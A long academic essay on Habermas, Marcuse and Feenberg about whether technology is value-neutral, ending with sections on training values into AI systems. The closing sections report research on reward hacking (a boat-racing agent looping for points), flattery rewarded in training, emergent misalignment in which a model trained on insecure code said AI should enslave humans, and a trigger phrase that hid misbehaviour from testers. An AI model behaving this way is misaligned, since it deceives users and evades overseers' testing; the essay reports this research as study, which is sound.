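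Jütten (2011), in *The Colonization Thesis*, stresses that Habermas saw this as partly a relief. When tradition settles fewer questions, people have more to argue about, and markets and offices spare them some of the arguments. Habermas did not want to abolish either. He spoke of "colonisation" only where money and power take over tasks that depend on mutual understanding. In the book's closing chapter, *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, he left the question of where this happens to empirical research. He also thought colonisation explained some of the protests of the time, which were less about pay than about ways of life. Some protesters objected to the pressure to compete, which by then extended to elementary school.

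His main example was the welfare state, including its care of old people. Marcuse had proposed measuring how much care a society could provide. Habermas asked what happens when an administration provides it. A widow who can no longer cook has a need tied to her marriage, her street and her history. To get help, she has to present it as an individual legal claim. Officials then consider only the parts of her situation that the rules cover, and often pay her money for them. Habermas called this a "violent abstraction". He thought it could change how she sees herself and how she gets on with friends and neighbours, who might also become less willing to help. Yet the law also gives her security she would otherwise lack, so it both protects and reduces her freedom.

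Habermas first called welfare law the model case of colonisation. By 1992 he had withdrawn the claim, because he no longer believed that such law had to undermine the freedom it was meant to protect. Jütten accepts the general diagnosis but thinks Habermas explained it badly. Habermas argued that families and schools stop working properly when money and power take them over, but such a breakdown does not by itself show that anyone has been wronged. In Jütten's view, the old woman has a complaint because she could reasonably expect better care than the office gives her.

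Jütten's objection about money is more damaging. Habermas held that power needs justification because the person who takes orders is at a disadvantage, whereas exchange as such disadvantages neither side. Jütten replies, following Marx, that people without property have to sell their labour to live, so hiring them is not an exchange between equals. Marcuse had made much the same point against Weber when he wrote about hunger. Habermas acknowledged that workers had resisted the labour market, but he thought higher wages and social insurance had made the employee's role bearable. If workers accept the role for those reasons, a long recession could make them stop.

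Habermas defended the same boundary at the end of his life. Renn reports that in 2025 Habermas objected to a proposal to name an AI system for conflict resolution after him, arguing that nobody can delegate human understanding to a machine.

### How much of Marcuse Habermas kept

Iijima reads the 1968 essay as an attempt to rescue Marcuse's theory and finds in it the first form of Habermas's later division between system and lifeworld. If people cannot replace technical reason, they can only confine it, and to do that they need an account of what lies outside it. In 1968 Habermas called what lies outside it "interaction", and he later developed the idea into the lifeworld.

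Iijima finds a similar pattern in the two men's conversation of July 1977, shortly before the Red Army Faction's campaign of terror in West Germany peaked. Marcuse said that reason was rooted in the human drives, in an erotic energy that holds destruction back. Habermas granted that people share a rough sense of a better life but pointed out that they disagree about what it requires in a given case. He therefore looked for reason in uncoerced agreement. Iijima thinks Habermas had a personal stake in saving what he could. In a 1978 letter, Habermas told Marcuse that in the 1950s he had found in him a connection with contemporary philosophy and with political action, such as the protests against nuclear weapons, both of which he missed in Adorno.

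The case for continuity is strong, and Feenberg also traces the colonisation thesis partly to Marcuse. But Habermas was also reworking Weber and the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács, and Iijima presents Marcuse as just one of several sources. "Rescue" is also a generous word, since Iijima observes that Habermas eventually gave up the idea of a society that consciously organises itself as a whole. By 1981 he expected people to resist the system where it invaded their lives, but no longer expected them to take it over as a whole. His theory retained Marcuse's diagnosis without Marcuse's hope of rebuilding production around other ends.

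### Is "value-neutral" a fair summary?

Commentators often say that Habermas regarded technology as value-neutral. Three of his statements bear on different aspects of this. One is his claim that technology is a project of the whole human species, which concerns neutrality in form and leaves open what people build.

Yet in the same essay Habermas wrote that "social interests still determine the direction, functions, and pace of technical progress". This counts against neutrality in design, but not decisively, because values could explain why a technology exists without explaining its design. A government may pay for missiles instead of tractors because of the interests it serves, while its engineers find that only one missile design works.

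Feenberg recalls that Habermas went further in an earlier essay, arguing that science cannot settle the choice between technologies that perform the same function equally well, and that decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between options, merely brings in values of its own. Suppose that two boilers would each keep a school at 20 degrees. One is £20,000 cheaper, but the caretaker has to come back and tend it on 200 evenings a year. Over ten years that makes 2,000 evenings, so the cheaper boiler is the better buy only if the council values one of his evenings at less than £10. Arithmetic gives that threshold, but it cannot determine what an evening is worth. If engineers often face such choices, technology is not neutral in design.

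Feenberg complains that Habermas never explained how his remark about social interests fits his claim about the species, though Feenberg thinks the inconsistency can be resolved. Distinguishing form from design resolves it, because it can be true both that all boilers are attempts to control heat and that somebody's values decided which boiler the school got. Habermas had no need to deny that technology is neutral in use, since he defined work as choosing means to whatever end is given.

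The label "value-neutral" therefore fits what Habermas said about the form of technical action, but it is misleading as a description of his whole view of technology in the 1960s. He still made it hard to criticise particular designs. In the Korčula lecture he added that the interests directing technical progress had become identical with the interest in keeping the whole system going. If no group's interest can be singled out, there is little reason to ask who gained from a particular machine, which may help to explain why he did not pursue that question.

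### Technology as a third medium

Feenberg finds it odd that the index of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, a book about the "technicization" of everyday life, does not contain the word "technology". In the closing chapter, Habermas does say there are good reasons to fear nuclear power stations, genetic engineering and the central storage of private data, but he mostly treats these as problems of scale, with consequences too large for anyone to take responsibility for. He comes closer to design when he discusses broadcasting. He says that networks that send messages only from the centre outwards strengthen social control and that electronic media need not develop in that direction, but he does not extend the point to machines in general.

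Feenberg proposed to fill the gap by treating technology as a steering medium alongside money and power. Workers in a well-planned factory coordinate their movements with little discussion, because the layout of the equipment shows them what to do next. Someone who pays expects an equivalent in return, someone who holds power expects obedience, and someone who uses a device is expected to follow what the sociologist Bruno Latour calls prescriptions, the rules for operating it correctly. Each medium is also backed by something that makes people comply. The state can punish those who disobey, and a motorist who ignores the layout of the road is likely to crash.

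If technology is a medium, people can ask where it belongs, as Habermas asked about money and power. Feenberg's example is infant formula. In the 1930s and 1940s doctors campaigned against breastfeeding because they wrongly believed formula was healthier. Formula complicated the care of babies and opened up a huge market. In countries without clean water, its widespread use caused diarrhoea among infants, who then needed medical treatment.

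Torben Hviid Nielsen and Thomas Krogh suggested an objection to Feenberg. They said technology is so entangled with money, power and everyday life that nobody can draw a boundary around it, and that it is better described as the means by which money and power get into people's lives. Feenberg answered that money and power are just as entangled with each other, since the rich can buy influence and the powerful can enrich themselves. Habermas still distinguishes money and power as types, and Feenberg claims that he can distinguish technology in the same way.

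This answers the charge of entanglement, but the infant formula example shows why the charge was tempting. Milk powder would not have displaced breastfeeding without the companies that sold it and the doctors who recommended it, and it may be exactly what a mother who cannot breastfeed needs. Habermas also required more of a medium than that it save people discussion. Jütten explains that people must be able to measure it, hand it over and store it. Money easily meets these conditions, but people cannot store a factory's layout and exchange it later, as they can with money. Feenberg concedes that his analogy is loose, and says it is loose for power too.

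His practical point does not depend on the analogy. Machines do organise people without their being consulted, and a theory of colonisation limited to money and power will miss some of the ways this happens. But even with technology added, such a theory can be used only to decide where machines should be kept out. An assembly line belongs in a factory, but its design may still give managers more control over workers than production requires.

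## Whether efficiency alone settles how a machine is designed

We can judge whether an assembly line gives managers more control than production requires only if we know what production requires. Engineers usually answer that in terms of efficiency. If there were always a single most efficient design, the features of the line that workers disliked would be due to facts such as the cost of motors and the properties of steel, and Marcuse would have little to criticise in the machines themselves.

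### What goes into the ratio

Efficiency is output divided by input. In an invented example, a factory has to choose between two presses, and its accountant states everything in thousands of pounds a year.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 120 | 110 |
| Costs the firm pays | 80 | 80 |
| Efficiency | 1.50 | 1.375 |
| Cost of injuries to workers | 30 | 5 |
| Efficiency with injuries included | 1.09 | 1.29 |

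Machine A is more efficient if the accountant counts only what the firm pays, but machine B is more efficient if she also counts the injured workers' lost wages, treatment and pain. She uses the same formula both times and could use it in any society, as one would expect from Habermas's argument about the species. But she cannot apply it until someone has decided whose losses to include, which was Marcuse's point against Weber. B becomes more efficient once the firm has to count about 30 per cent of the injuries, so a law that made employers pay for a third of them would make B the more efficient press without changing either machine.

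Feenberg, who takes this argument from Marcuse's essay on Weber, says that anyone applying the idea of efficiency must decide what can be an input or an output, who may offer and acquire these things, and what counts as waste or a hazard. An economist might reply that the first calculation was just incomplete, because injuries are a real cost and better accounts would include them. This is reasonable, but somebody would still have to put a price on pain, much as the council had to put one on the school caretaker's evenings.

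### When several designs would work

Scholars of technology speak of "underdetermination" when more than one workable design meets the technical requirements. Feenberg adds that when the designs distribute power or wealth differently, the choice between them is political as well as technical. To show this in a real case, a historian needs evidence that the rival designs worked and that the choice affected somebody's power. Why people made the choice is a separate question, and evidence about it is usually harder to find.

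In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) used the early bicycle to argue that people can disagree about whether a machine works at all. The high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, had its pedals on the front wheel, so going faster at the same pedalling rate required a larger wheel. A 56-inch wheel carries the rider about 4.5 metres for each turn of the pedals. Athletic young men admired the speed. But the rider sat almost above the centre of the wheel, and if the wheel hit a large stone, he usually went over the handlebars. Women and elderly men regarded the machine as dangerous.

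Pinch and Bijker conclude that there were in effect two machines, a "macho" one and an "unsafe" one, and that each led to its own line of designs. In the first line, makers used ever larger front wheels and were still producing new models in 1892. In the second, they lowered the wheel and moved the saddle back, as in the Xtraordinary of 1878 and Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879. Historians who describe a direct progression to the modern bicycle tend to give Lawson's machine an important place, but it was a commercial failure. Some designs that now look like amusing dead ends went into commercial production.

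The bicycle case shows well that "works" can mean different things to different people, but it is weaker evidence that power decided the outcome. According to Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the design settled after nineteen years into low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres. A chain can make a 28-inch wheel turn twice for each turn of the pedals, which covers the same 4.5 metres as the big wheel did. Once the chain drive worked well, a racer and an elderly man could ride much the same machine. An engineer could fairly say that a technical improvement had removed the conflict and that the better design had won.

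Riders could also refuse to buy a bicycle they disliked, whereas in workplaces one group buys the machine and another has to use it. *The Social Construction of Technology* supplements Pinch and Bijker's approach with ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations, and some such addition seems necessary to explain workplace machines.

### The machinist and the tape

A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts metal to a required shape. Machinists traditionally guided it with cranks and levers, and their skill gave them a good deal of control over the pace of work. After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to automate the job. The historian Noble (1979) compared them in *Social Choice in Machine Design*.

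General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back produced identical parts. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began developing the other method, numerical control, for the US Air Force in 1949 and first demonstrated it in 1952. A programmer could work in an office, without the machinist, turning the engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the cutting tool's path and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

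According to Noble, record-playback was at least as reliable as numerical control and accurate to within a thousandth of an inch. It needed no programmers or computers, so it seemed ideal for small workshops, yet small firms never saw it. Giddings and Lewis, a leading maker of numerical controls, bought Gisholt and shelved Gisholt's record-playback system, and General Electric never really marketed its own.

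Noble attributes much of this to managers' desire for control. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback asked for something that would "do what we say, not what we do". A General Electric engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control put the process firmly in the hands of management, and added, "why shouldn't we have it?" In 1946 machinists had led the biggest strike in General Electric's history. Soon afterwards the company's engineers, whose own association had bitterly opposed the strike, began the automation project and kept it secret.

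Noble acknowledges that there were also technical and financial reasons for choosing numerical control. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that neither record-playback nor a machinist working by hand could produce. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the costly fittings that hold the metal and guide the cutter. The military spent at least 62 million dollars on it between 1949 and 1959, and paid for more than 100 machines in contractors' factories. The demand for complicated parts explains why the Air Force chose numerical control, but not why nobody sold record-playback to workshops that made simpler ones. The subsidy could explain that, since manufacturers had good reason to build what the military was paying for, whether or not they cared about controlling machinists. The interviews therefore establish that managers wanted to control machinists, but not how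 much this influenced the choice of technology.

Hardly anybody knew which system was more efficient for an ordinary workshop, so the fact that one system won does not show that it was more efficient. Noble found that firms rarely checked whether a new machine had paid for itself, and that one department's savings could appear as costs in another department's budget. The manufacturers were competing to meet the Air Force's specifications and had little reason to keep the price down.

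Managers did not get all the control they had hoped for. Drills wandered, cutters wore down and programs contained mistakes, so a skilled operator still had to stand by and intervene. Operators used the cutting-speed dial to slow the work, often to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 per cent. Others ran into trouble when they locked the dials, which operators needed to make usable parts.

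*Forces of Production*, Noble's later book, had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. In an exchange of letters in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows both doubted that numerical control had to make workers less skilled. Kuttner, who ran a tool company, wrote that the firms that separated programming from cutting had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines. He thought that in most other workshops the new equipment made workers more skilled. This objection applies more to the book than to Noble's 1979 essay, which had already reported that the expected loss of skill had mostly not happened.

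The essay also compares two factories that used the same types of computer-controlled machine. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, operators could not edit the programs, and managers often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators learned programming and routinely changed the programs to suit themselves. They had a powerful union, with a shop steward whose job was to examine new computer systems. Noble offers Kongsberg as evidence that workers can gain control over technology. But the union, rather than the equipment, distinguished the two plants, so the comparison is better evidence that the same machines can be used differently than that machines can be designed differently.

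Design still matters in this comparison, because operators could edit programs only on a machine that allowed editing. Noble also cites a 1968 British study by Erik Christiansen, who found that machinists kept both their old pay scale and control of the whole process only where they used record-playback equipment or a simpler system that they could set with plugs. Christiansen found just six record-playback machines, so the evidence is thin, but it bears directly on the effect of design.

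### The Long Island bridges

The best-known example of politics in design comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. As Feenberg retells it, the New York planner Robert Moses specified bridges over an early expressway that were slightly too low for city buses, so poor people from Manhattan, who depended on buses, could not get to the beaches on Long Island. The specified height of the bridges seemed to contain a class and racial bias.

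The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this account in 1999, three years after Feenberg repeated it. He pointed out that the rules for such parkways already excluded buses and that people could reach Long Island by other roads. If he is right, the bridges kept out hardly anyone who could otherwise have come. Low bridges could still have mattered later, because repealing the ban would have been easier than rebuilding them. The story illustrates how the height of a bridge could exclude people, but it is poor evidence that the height of these bridges did, or that Moses chose it for that purpose.

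### Bias without a biased designer

Feenberg's general account of bias in design does not depend on what Moses intended. Feenberg compares machines to a culturally biased test that examiners administer fairly. Suppose an arithmetic question is about mooring fees for a yacht. The examiners mark every answer by the same key, but children who have never heard of a mooring lose time working out what the question means. Feenberg calls this *formal bias*, as opposed to *substantive bias*, such as an examiner marking minority children down. Nobody could find the formal bias by studying only the test, because it depends on who takes it.

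An engineer could describe everything inside a machine in terms of efficiency and correct operation, but a visitor might see whose interests it serves only by watching people work at it. Feenberg proposed treating technology as a medium like money and power, which allows critics to object when it spreads too far. He also wanted them to look for bias toward certain interests where technology is in its proper place.

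He imagines Habermas replying that this confuses a principle with its applications. People often apply moral principles badly, but nobody concludes that the principles are at fault. Technical principles might likewise be neutral even if every actual machine favours someone.

Feenberg answers that moral principles can be used to judge their own misuse. If a council invokes fairness only when this benefits the councillors' friends, it is acting unfairly, and its critics can say so by appealing to fairness. But a one-sided use of efficiency is not itself inefficient. The accountant who left out the injuries would find no error in her arithmetic, and managers who make a job more painful may truthfully report a higher return on capital. Feenberg complains that such "technical alibis" keep the design of work out of public discussion.

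This difference seems real, although moral principles do not correct themselves either. Slave-owners signed declarations that all men were equal, and other people had to hold them to it. But Feenberg's argument does not refute Habermas. Efficiency cannot reveal an unfair design because it contains no standard of fairness, so Feenberg needs the principle of efficiency to be neutral in form, much as Habermas said it was. He concludes that people should judge technology by moral norms and argue about it in public, which Habermas could accept. He adds a reason to start that argument while engineers are still designing the machine.

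### Making room for this in Habermas

Oraldi tries to show that Habermas's early theory can include such criticism. His distinction between technique and technology separates two things that the Greek word *techne* combined. Technique concerns procedures, such as how to cook a meal well, while technology concerns action through things people have made, such as a windmill or a washing machine. A procedure could then be neutral even if the equipment built for it favours somebody.

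Habermas's own writing gives this some support. Oraldi notes that in his 1954 essay Habermas had rejected the popular view that technology is a neutral instrument whose good or bad effects depend only on people's moral energy. Oraldi also takes from Winner the idea that some equipment requires, or at least suits, a particular social arrangement. An atom bomb needs a strict chain of command, because the alternative is too dangerous. Solar panels suit local democratic control, although a dictatorship can use them too.

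A more ambitious part of the proposal is that technology serves two general human interests, controlling material things and expressing meaning. Oraldi points out that people meet and talk through telephones and video games, so describing these only as instruments is misleading. Habermas could reply that the telephone carries the sound and the callers do the interacting. That is true, but a designer decides who can speak, how many people they can reach and whether anyone can answer, so the equipment affects the conversation more than a hammer would.

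Oraldi is less convincing when he says that weapons have been political in every age because their users must always divide the world into friends and enemies. A hunter aiming at a deer makes no such division, and Oraldi himself mentions that the first weapons served to gather fruit and kill animals. His general point about particular interests in design does not depend on this example, but it does not help a critic find the interests in a given machine, which still requires the sort of evidence Noble collected.

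### Marcuse in a design workshop

Researchers have recently tried to apply Marcuse's ideas to a technology while it is still changing. In *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers*, Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues (2026) asked 27 freelancers what AI tools would help them work together. Freelancers often form short-lived teams and have no employer to provide training or shared software. The researchers chose the participants from 111 applicants recruited through the platform Upwork. They were aged 18 to 39 and included programmers, designers, writers and virtual assistants.

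The group sessions took place on Zoom in April and May 2024. After a short tutorial on generative AI, the participants criticised existing tools, imagined better ones and discussed how to get from one to the other. They used the image generator DALL-E to picture their ideas, which helped those who could not draw. They then continued the discussion online for three months, and two researchers sorted the material into themes.

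Many participants said that AI gave them generic answers. One, who taught other freelancers, complained that its examples had nothing to do with where the learners lived. Another preferred Reddit, where the people answering had faced the same problem. Participants also worried about losing skills, and about giving a client text that the same program might produce for someone else. They wanted AI to assist a team without leading it, and a human coordinator to keep its suggestions from sidetracking the discussion. Imteyaz and colleagues recommend "productive friction", which means slowing automated answers so that people stop and discuss them.

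Imteyaz and colleagues interpret these views as resistance to what Marcuse called technological rationality. This seems right for some of them. One participant wanted to choose projects and schedule tasks personally rather than leave those decisions to AI. But others wanted AI to be more efficient, which does not in itself mean they rejected efficiency as the standard. One freelancer said that ChatGPT misread simple problems and wasted his time, and another hoped that AI would save time on clarifications.

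The method also encouraged criticism, since the researchers built critical theory into the sessions and made finding faults the first task. In several of the printed quotations, the reference to collaboration appears only in brackets that the researchers added. They acknowledge that they included no strong sceptics of AI, that they studied opinions rather than team performance, and that participants were criticising generative AI with a tool that had similar faults. The complaints about context concern the tools of 2024, and later tools may well do better. Since nobody built the proposed tool, the study cannot show whether friction would help a team or merely annoy it. But it shows that people without AI expertise can turn a concern about control into a fairly definite request, such as an assistant that stays in the background while a human coordinator directs the team.

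### From machines to science

Programmers could build such an assistant with existing methods, and the same is true of the other designs. Both kinds of automatic machine tool relied on the same mechanics, as did the high-wheeler and the safety bicycle. These cases support, to varying degrees, Marcuse's claim that other machines are possible. His stronger claim was that scientists in a free society would conceive of nature differently and establish different facts.

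According to Feenberg (2008), in *Between Reason and Experience*, Marcuse wanted a form of reason that includes its own ends, as a Greek potter's knowledge included what a good pot is. Medicine is the nearest modern equivalent, because healing is part of what doctors learn to do, and one could ask other technical professions to adopt a similar mission. But the ends would belong to reason itself, and not just to a profession's code, only if things could lack something they ought to have, as unformed clay lacks the shape of the pot. Modern science does not describe nature in this way, and Feenberg says Marcuse never developed the theory of being he would have needed instead.

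The closest thing to evidence for the stronger claim comes from the other half of Pinch and Bijker's paper, which is about science. They hold that sociologists should explain scientists' acceptance of true and false beliefs in the same way. One of their examples is the response to David Bohm, a physicist who in 1952 proposed an interpretation of quantum mechanics with "hidden variables", properties of particles that the standard theory leaves out. Other physicists kept citing a proof by John von Neumann that no such theory was possible, and made little attempt to check it. If this account is right, habit and authority helped decide which theories physicists pursued.

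Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics still gives Marcuse less support than he needs. It makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics for ordinary experiments, so physicists who followed Bohm would have interpreted the same results differently. Pinch and Bijker also give no reason to think that rejecting his interpretation served employers or generals. And Marcuse believed that modern science was far more objectively valid than what came before, which fits awkwardly with Pinch and Bijker's view that there is "nothing epistemologically special" about scientific knowledge.

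Susen (2020), in *No Escape from the Technosystem?*, reports that in a later book Feenberg gave social forces a role in the "definition, selection, and application" of scientific principles. The history of machine tools is good evidence that they affect selection and application, because the Air Force and the manufacturers chose which known principles to develop and for whom. Evidence that they also affect definition would have to include a case in which a different society arrived at a different principle, and none of these studies contains one.

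## Whether values can be trained into an AI system's reasoning

AI offers a new way to test Marcuse's stronger claim. Engineers who build a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, train the way it reasons. When engineers build a lathe, they choose its parts and controls but do the reasoning themselves. If anyone can build ends into technical reason itself, the engineers who train language models should be able to.

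### Three things "building values in" can mean

Suppose a town uses an AI system to plan home visits to its elderly residents. Someone who wants to build values into the system might want any of these:

1. *An end for an optimiser.* Engineers tell the system to minimise missed visits, and it looks for the rota that does this best. They could just as easily tell it to minimise mileage.
2. *A trained disposition.* The system reliably acts with care, even in situations nobody mentioned to it. If a resident stops answering the phone, it alerts somebody, although no visit has been missed.
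3. *A standard of good reasoning.* One possible rota saves hours by leaving a confused man locked in his house. The system treats that rota as a mistake, much as it would treat one that put a carer in two places at once.

Neither philosopher wrote about machines of this kind, so we have to infer what each would allow from what he said about other technology. Habermas could easily accept giving an optimiser a goal, since finding the best means to it is what he calls "work". He could accept a trained disposition as a product of technical control, as when a shepherd trains a dog, though he would probably deny that the machine had adopted a norm. He would not have let a moral standard into technical reasoning, because he would have left the townspeople to argue about whether a rota is decent. But he could allow such a standard in a system that really took part in the argument.

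Values could enter an AI system as a goal to optimise, a trained disposition or a changed standard of reasoning. Marcuse could accept all three, but only the last would have given him what he wanted in 1964, a form of reason that judges ends as well as means. Turning values into technical tasks only gives an optimiser its goal. The new sensibility, which would make cruelty intolerable to people, resembles a trained disposition.

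Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argue that no technology used on a large scale is "value neutral", because each one makes some outcomes more likely and rules others out. Habermas could accept this, because the claim is about technology's effects and is compatible with technology being neutral in form. A railway makes commuting more likely wherever people build one, but building it is still a matter of aiming, checking and correcting.

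Gabriel and Ghazavi also argue that people can build richer values into an AI system than into a hammer, because the system responds to its surroundings and makes choices. We can ask whether an AI system is itself compassionate, whereas with a car we can ask only whether its designers showed concern for pedestrians. By compassion they mean a standing disposition, which consists in what the system would do in many different circumstances, so a single kind reply is very little evidence of it. This is a good case for the possibility of trained dispositions. It doesn't show that compassion could become part of sound reasoning, and they note that if the orthogonality thesis is correct, skill at finding means will not by itself produce good ends.

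### Reward and drift

Developers usually train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict how texts continue. They then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out responses and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, people compared the model's answers, a separate model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The core of what the developers try to maximise is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

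E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request and y is an answer to it. The reward r(x, y) is a number for how good the answer is, and E means the average over many requests and answers. The model in training is π, and π₀ is the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. It is the average, over answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under π and its probability under π₀. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. The number β sets how strongly divergence is penalized.

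Developers add the penalty because the reward only approximates what they want. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It went round in circles, crashing into things and collecting points, and never finished the race. The penalty keeps a language model near its starting point, which limits how far it can exploit such flaws in the reward.

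In an invented example, someone asks whether a business plan with a serious fault is any good. Of the starting model's answers, 20 per cent identify the fault and the rest are flattering. The developers give a frank answer a reward of 1 and a flattering answer 0, and set β at 0.5.

| Share of frank answers | Average reward | Drift (KL) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
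| 65% | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

The best-scoring model names the fault about 65 per cent of the time. A model that always named it would earn the full reward, but it would have drifted so far from the original that its overall score would be no better than the original's. If the developers rewarded flattery instead and changed nothing else, the best-scoring model would name the fault only about 3 per cent of the time.

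This favours Habermas, because the same procedure produces a frank adviser or a flatterer depending on a number that somebody supplies from outside. Developers have said much the same. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2018 paper in which Leike and colleagues call their approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people can supply enough feedback.

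The starting model is harder to replace. In the example, equal rewards brought frankness to 65 per cent and flattery to 97 per cent, because the model was already inclined to flatter. An answer the starting model would never give stays at zero however large its reward. The people who wrote and selected the model's initial training text have therefore influenced its conduct before anyone chooses a reward.

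Smart and colleagues object more generally to treating the method as neutral. They read 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024 and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a substitute for values, and 90 per cent treated values as measurable. In 87 per cent, the method relied on maximising utility, a single number for how good an outcome is. Smart and colleagues argue that researchers who adopt this framework are committed to a view of human values as individual, unchanging and comparable on one scale. Someone who thinks that no amount of convenience could justify breaking a promise to a dying friend can tell such a system only which of two answers she prefers.

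A method that accepts any values, so long as people express them as preferences, suits some values better than others. Marcuse made a similar point about physics when he said that matter's openness to any purpose was itself a definite trait.

The percentages need some care. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers on training models with human feedback and followed the papers that cited them, so they were likely to find a lot about preferences. Their readers agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as measurable, but only 53 per cent of the time on whether its picture of values was "thick" (rooted in a particular social life) or "thin". But the main objection depends on how the method works, not on how many papers use it.

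The objection to training an AI system on a single reward based on people's preferences is that the design is not neutral. Developers could use several rewards, or forbid certain actions whatever the reward, but they would still be trying something, checking the result and correcting it. Habermas could even agree with the objection, because a record of what people prefer does not show what they could justify to each other.

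### Training on written principles

Anthropic also trains its Claude models on written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. In the basic version, the model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle and revises it accordingly. Developers then train the model on the revised answers. The model also compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its judgements can replace human ones in setting the reward.

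*Living constitutions* (2026) describes the 2023 document as a set of brief rules for which response the model should choose. Anthropic took them from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and an earlier set of rules from the AI company DeepMind. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the text Anthropic published in January 2026 instead spends 79 pages explaining why Claude should behave in certain ways, in the hope that a model able to understand reasons will generalise better than one trained to follow rules. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways".

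*Living constitutions* reports that Claude's current constitution gives an argument for every value and rule it contains, and that these arguments are addressed directly to Claude. Its main author, the philosopher Amanda Askell, told Lawfare that Claude is almost its primary audience because the text plays such a strong role in training. According to Enterprise AI World, Claude also helps produce the training material, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values and rankings of possible responses.

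Anthropic still sets some firm rules, but it relies more on judgement because nobody can foresee every situation a rule must cover. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers this approach sturdier in principle when circumstances change. For example, a rule against giving medical advice might stop the home-care system from telling a carer that a resident's slurred speech could be a stroke. A system that had learned the rule's purpose, to keep people from acting on bad advice, would tell her to call an ambulance.

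This comes closer to what Marcuse wanted than the reward alone does. He asked for ends that operate in the construction of the machinery, and here a text about ends shapes the material from which the model learns to reason. If the method works as Anthropic hopes, the model practices moving from "this would hurt someone" to "so this is not a good plan" until that step becomes part of how it thinks through a problem.

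*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to instil values even earlier, in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. With help from AI agents, the researchers wrote a constitution, inspired by Claude's, that sets out which values to recognise, affirm and protect in the training data. Its first article requires that people be treated "as ends rather than means". This principle fits closely with what Marcuse wanted, but training a model on it does not guarantee that the model will act on it.

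Habermas has a strong reply that developers can swap the text as easily as the reward. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes models trained on four constitutions, using the same steps of criticism and revision for each. The constitutions were based on judging actions by their outcomes, a basic version of Kant's ethics, Aristotle's account of virtue, and Aristotle's notorious account of the principles that suit an inherently subordinate agent. In principle, a dictatorship could write 79 pages of reasons for obedience and train a model on those.

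It is an open question whether every text would work equally well. Suppose experimenters wrote a humane constitution and a cruel one, equally long and equally carefully argued, and trained separate copies of the same starting model on them. If the humane model behaved more consistently in new situations, that would be some evidence that humane ends fit better with the rest of what the model had learned about reasoning. It would not be conclusive, because the starting model would have learned from human writing, which contains far more defences of kindness than of cruelty. The experiment would still put Marcuse's hope for a different kind of reason into a testable form, which he never did himself.

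Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to be "a good person". An essay in Lawfare objects to this language of virtue and wisdom, arguing that it distorts the model's nature at least as much as it clarifies it, while making the model easier to market and to trust. The warning is sensible, since a document can describe a character that the training failed to produce. Askell acknowledged this when she said that training is hard. She hopes that publishing the document will at least let people tell whether a model's bad behaviour was intended or a mistake.

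### Insecure code and conduct in general

If values and abilities were separate parts of a model, a developer could teach it one bad habit at work without changing its conduct elsewhere. Betley, Tan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which somebody asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. The examples contained nothing about politics or how to treat people.

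The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned by their standards. In some, it said AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to people who were bored or unhappily married. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect was weaker in several other models.

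Training on secure code did not have this effect, so further training on code alone was not the cause. A model trained on the same insecure code also behaved normally when the users in the training examples had asked for the code for a computer security class. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. That model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

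In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation inside the retrained models and identified a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". In the original model, this pattern was strongest on text such as the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a well-behaved model begin to misbehave, and weakening it in a misaligned model made the bad answers rarer. The researchers could also largely undo the damage with a few hundred good examples. On this account, the model had already learned from human writing what sort of character hides a flaw in a stranger's program, and the retraining made it act more like that character in general.

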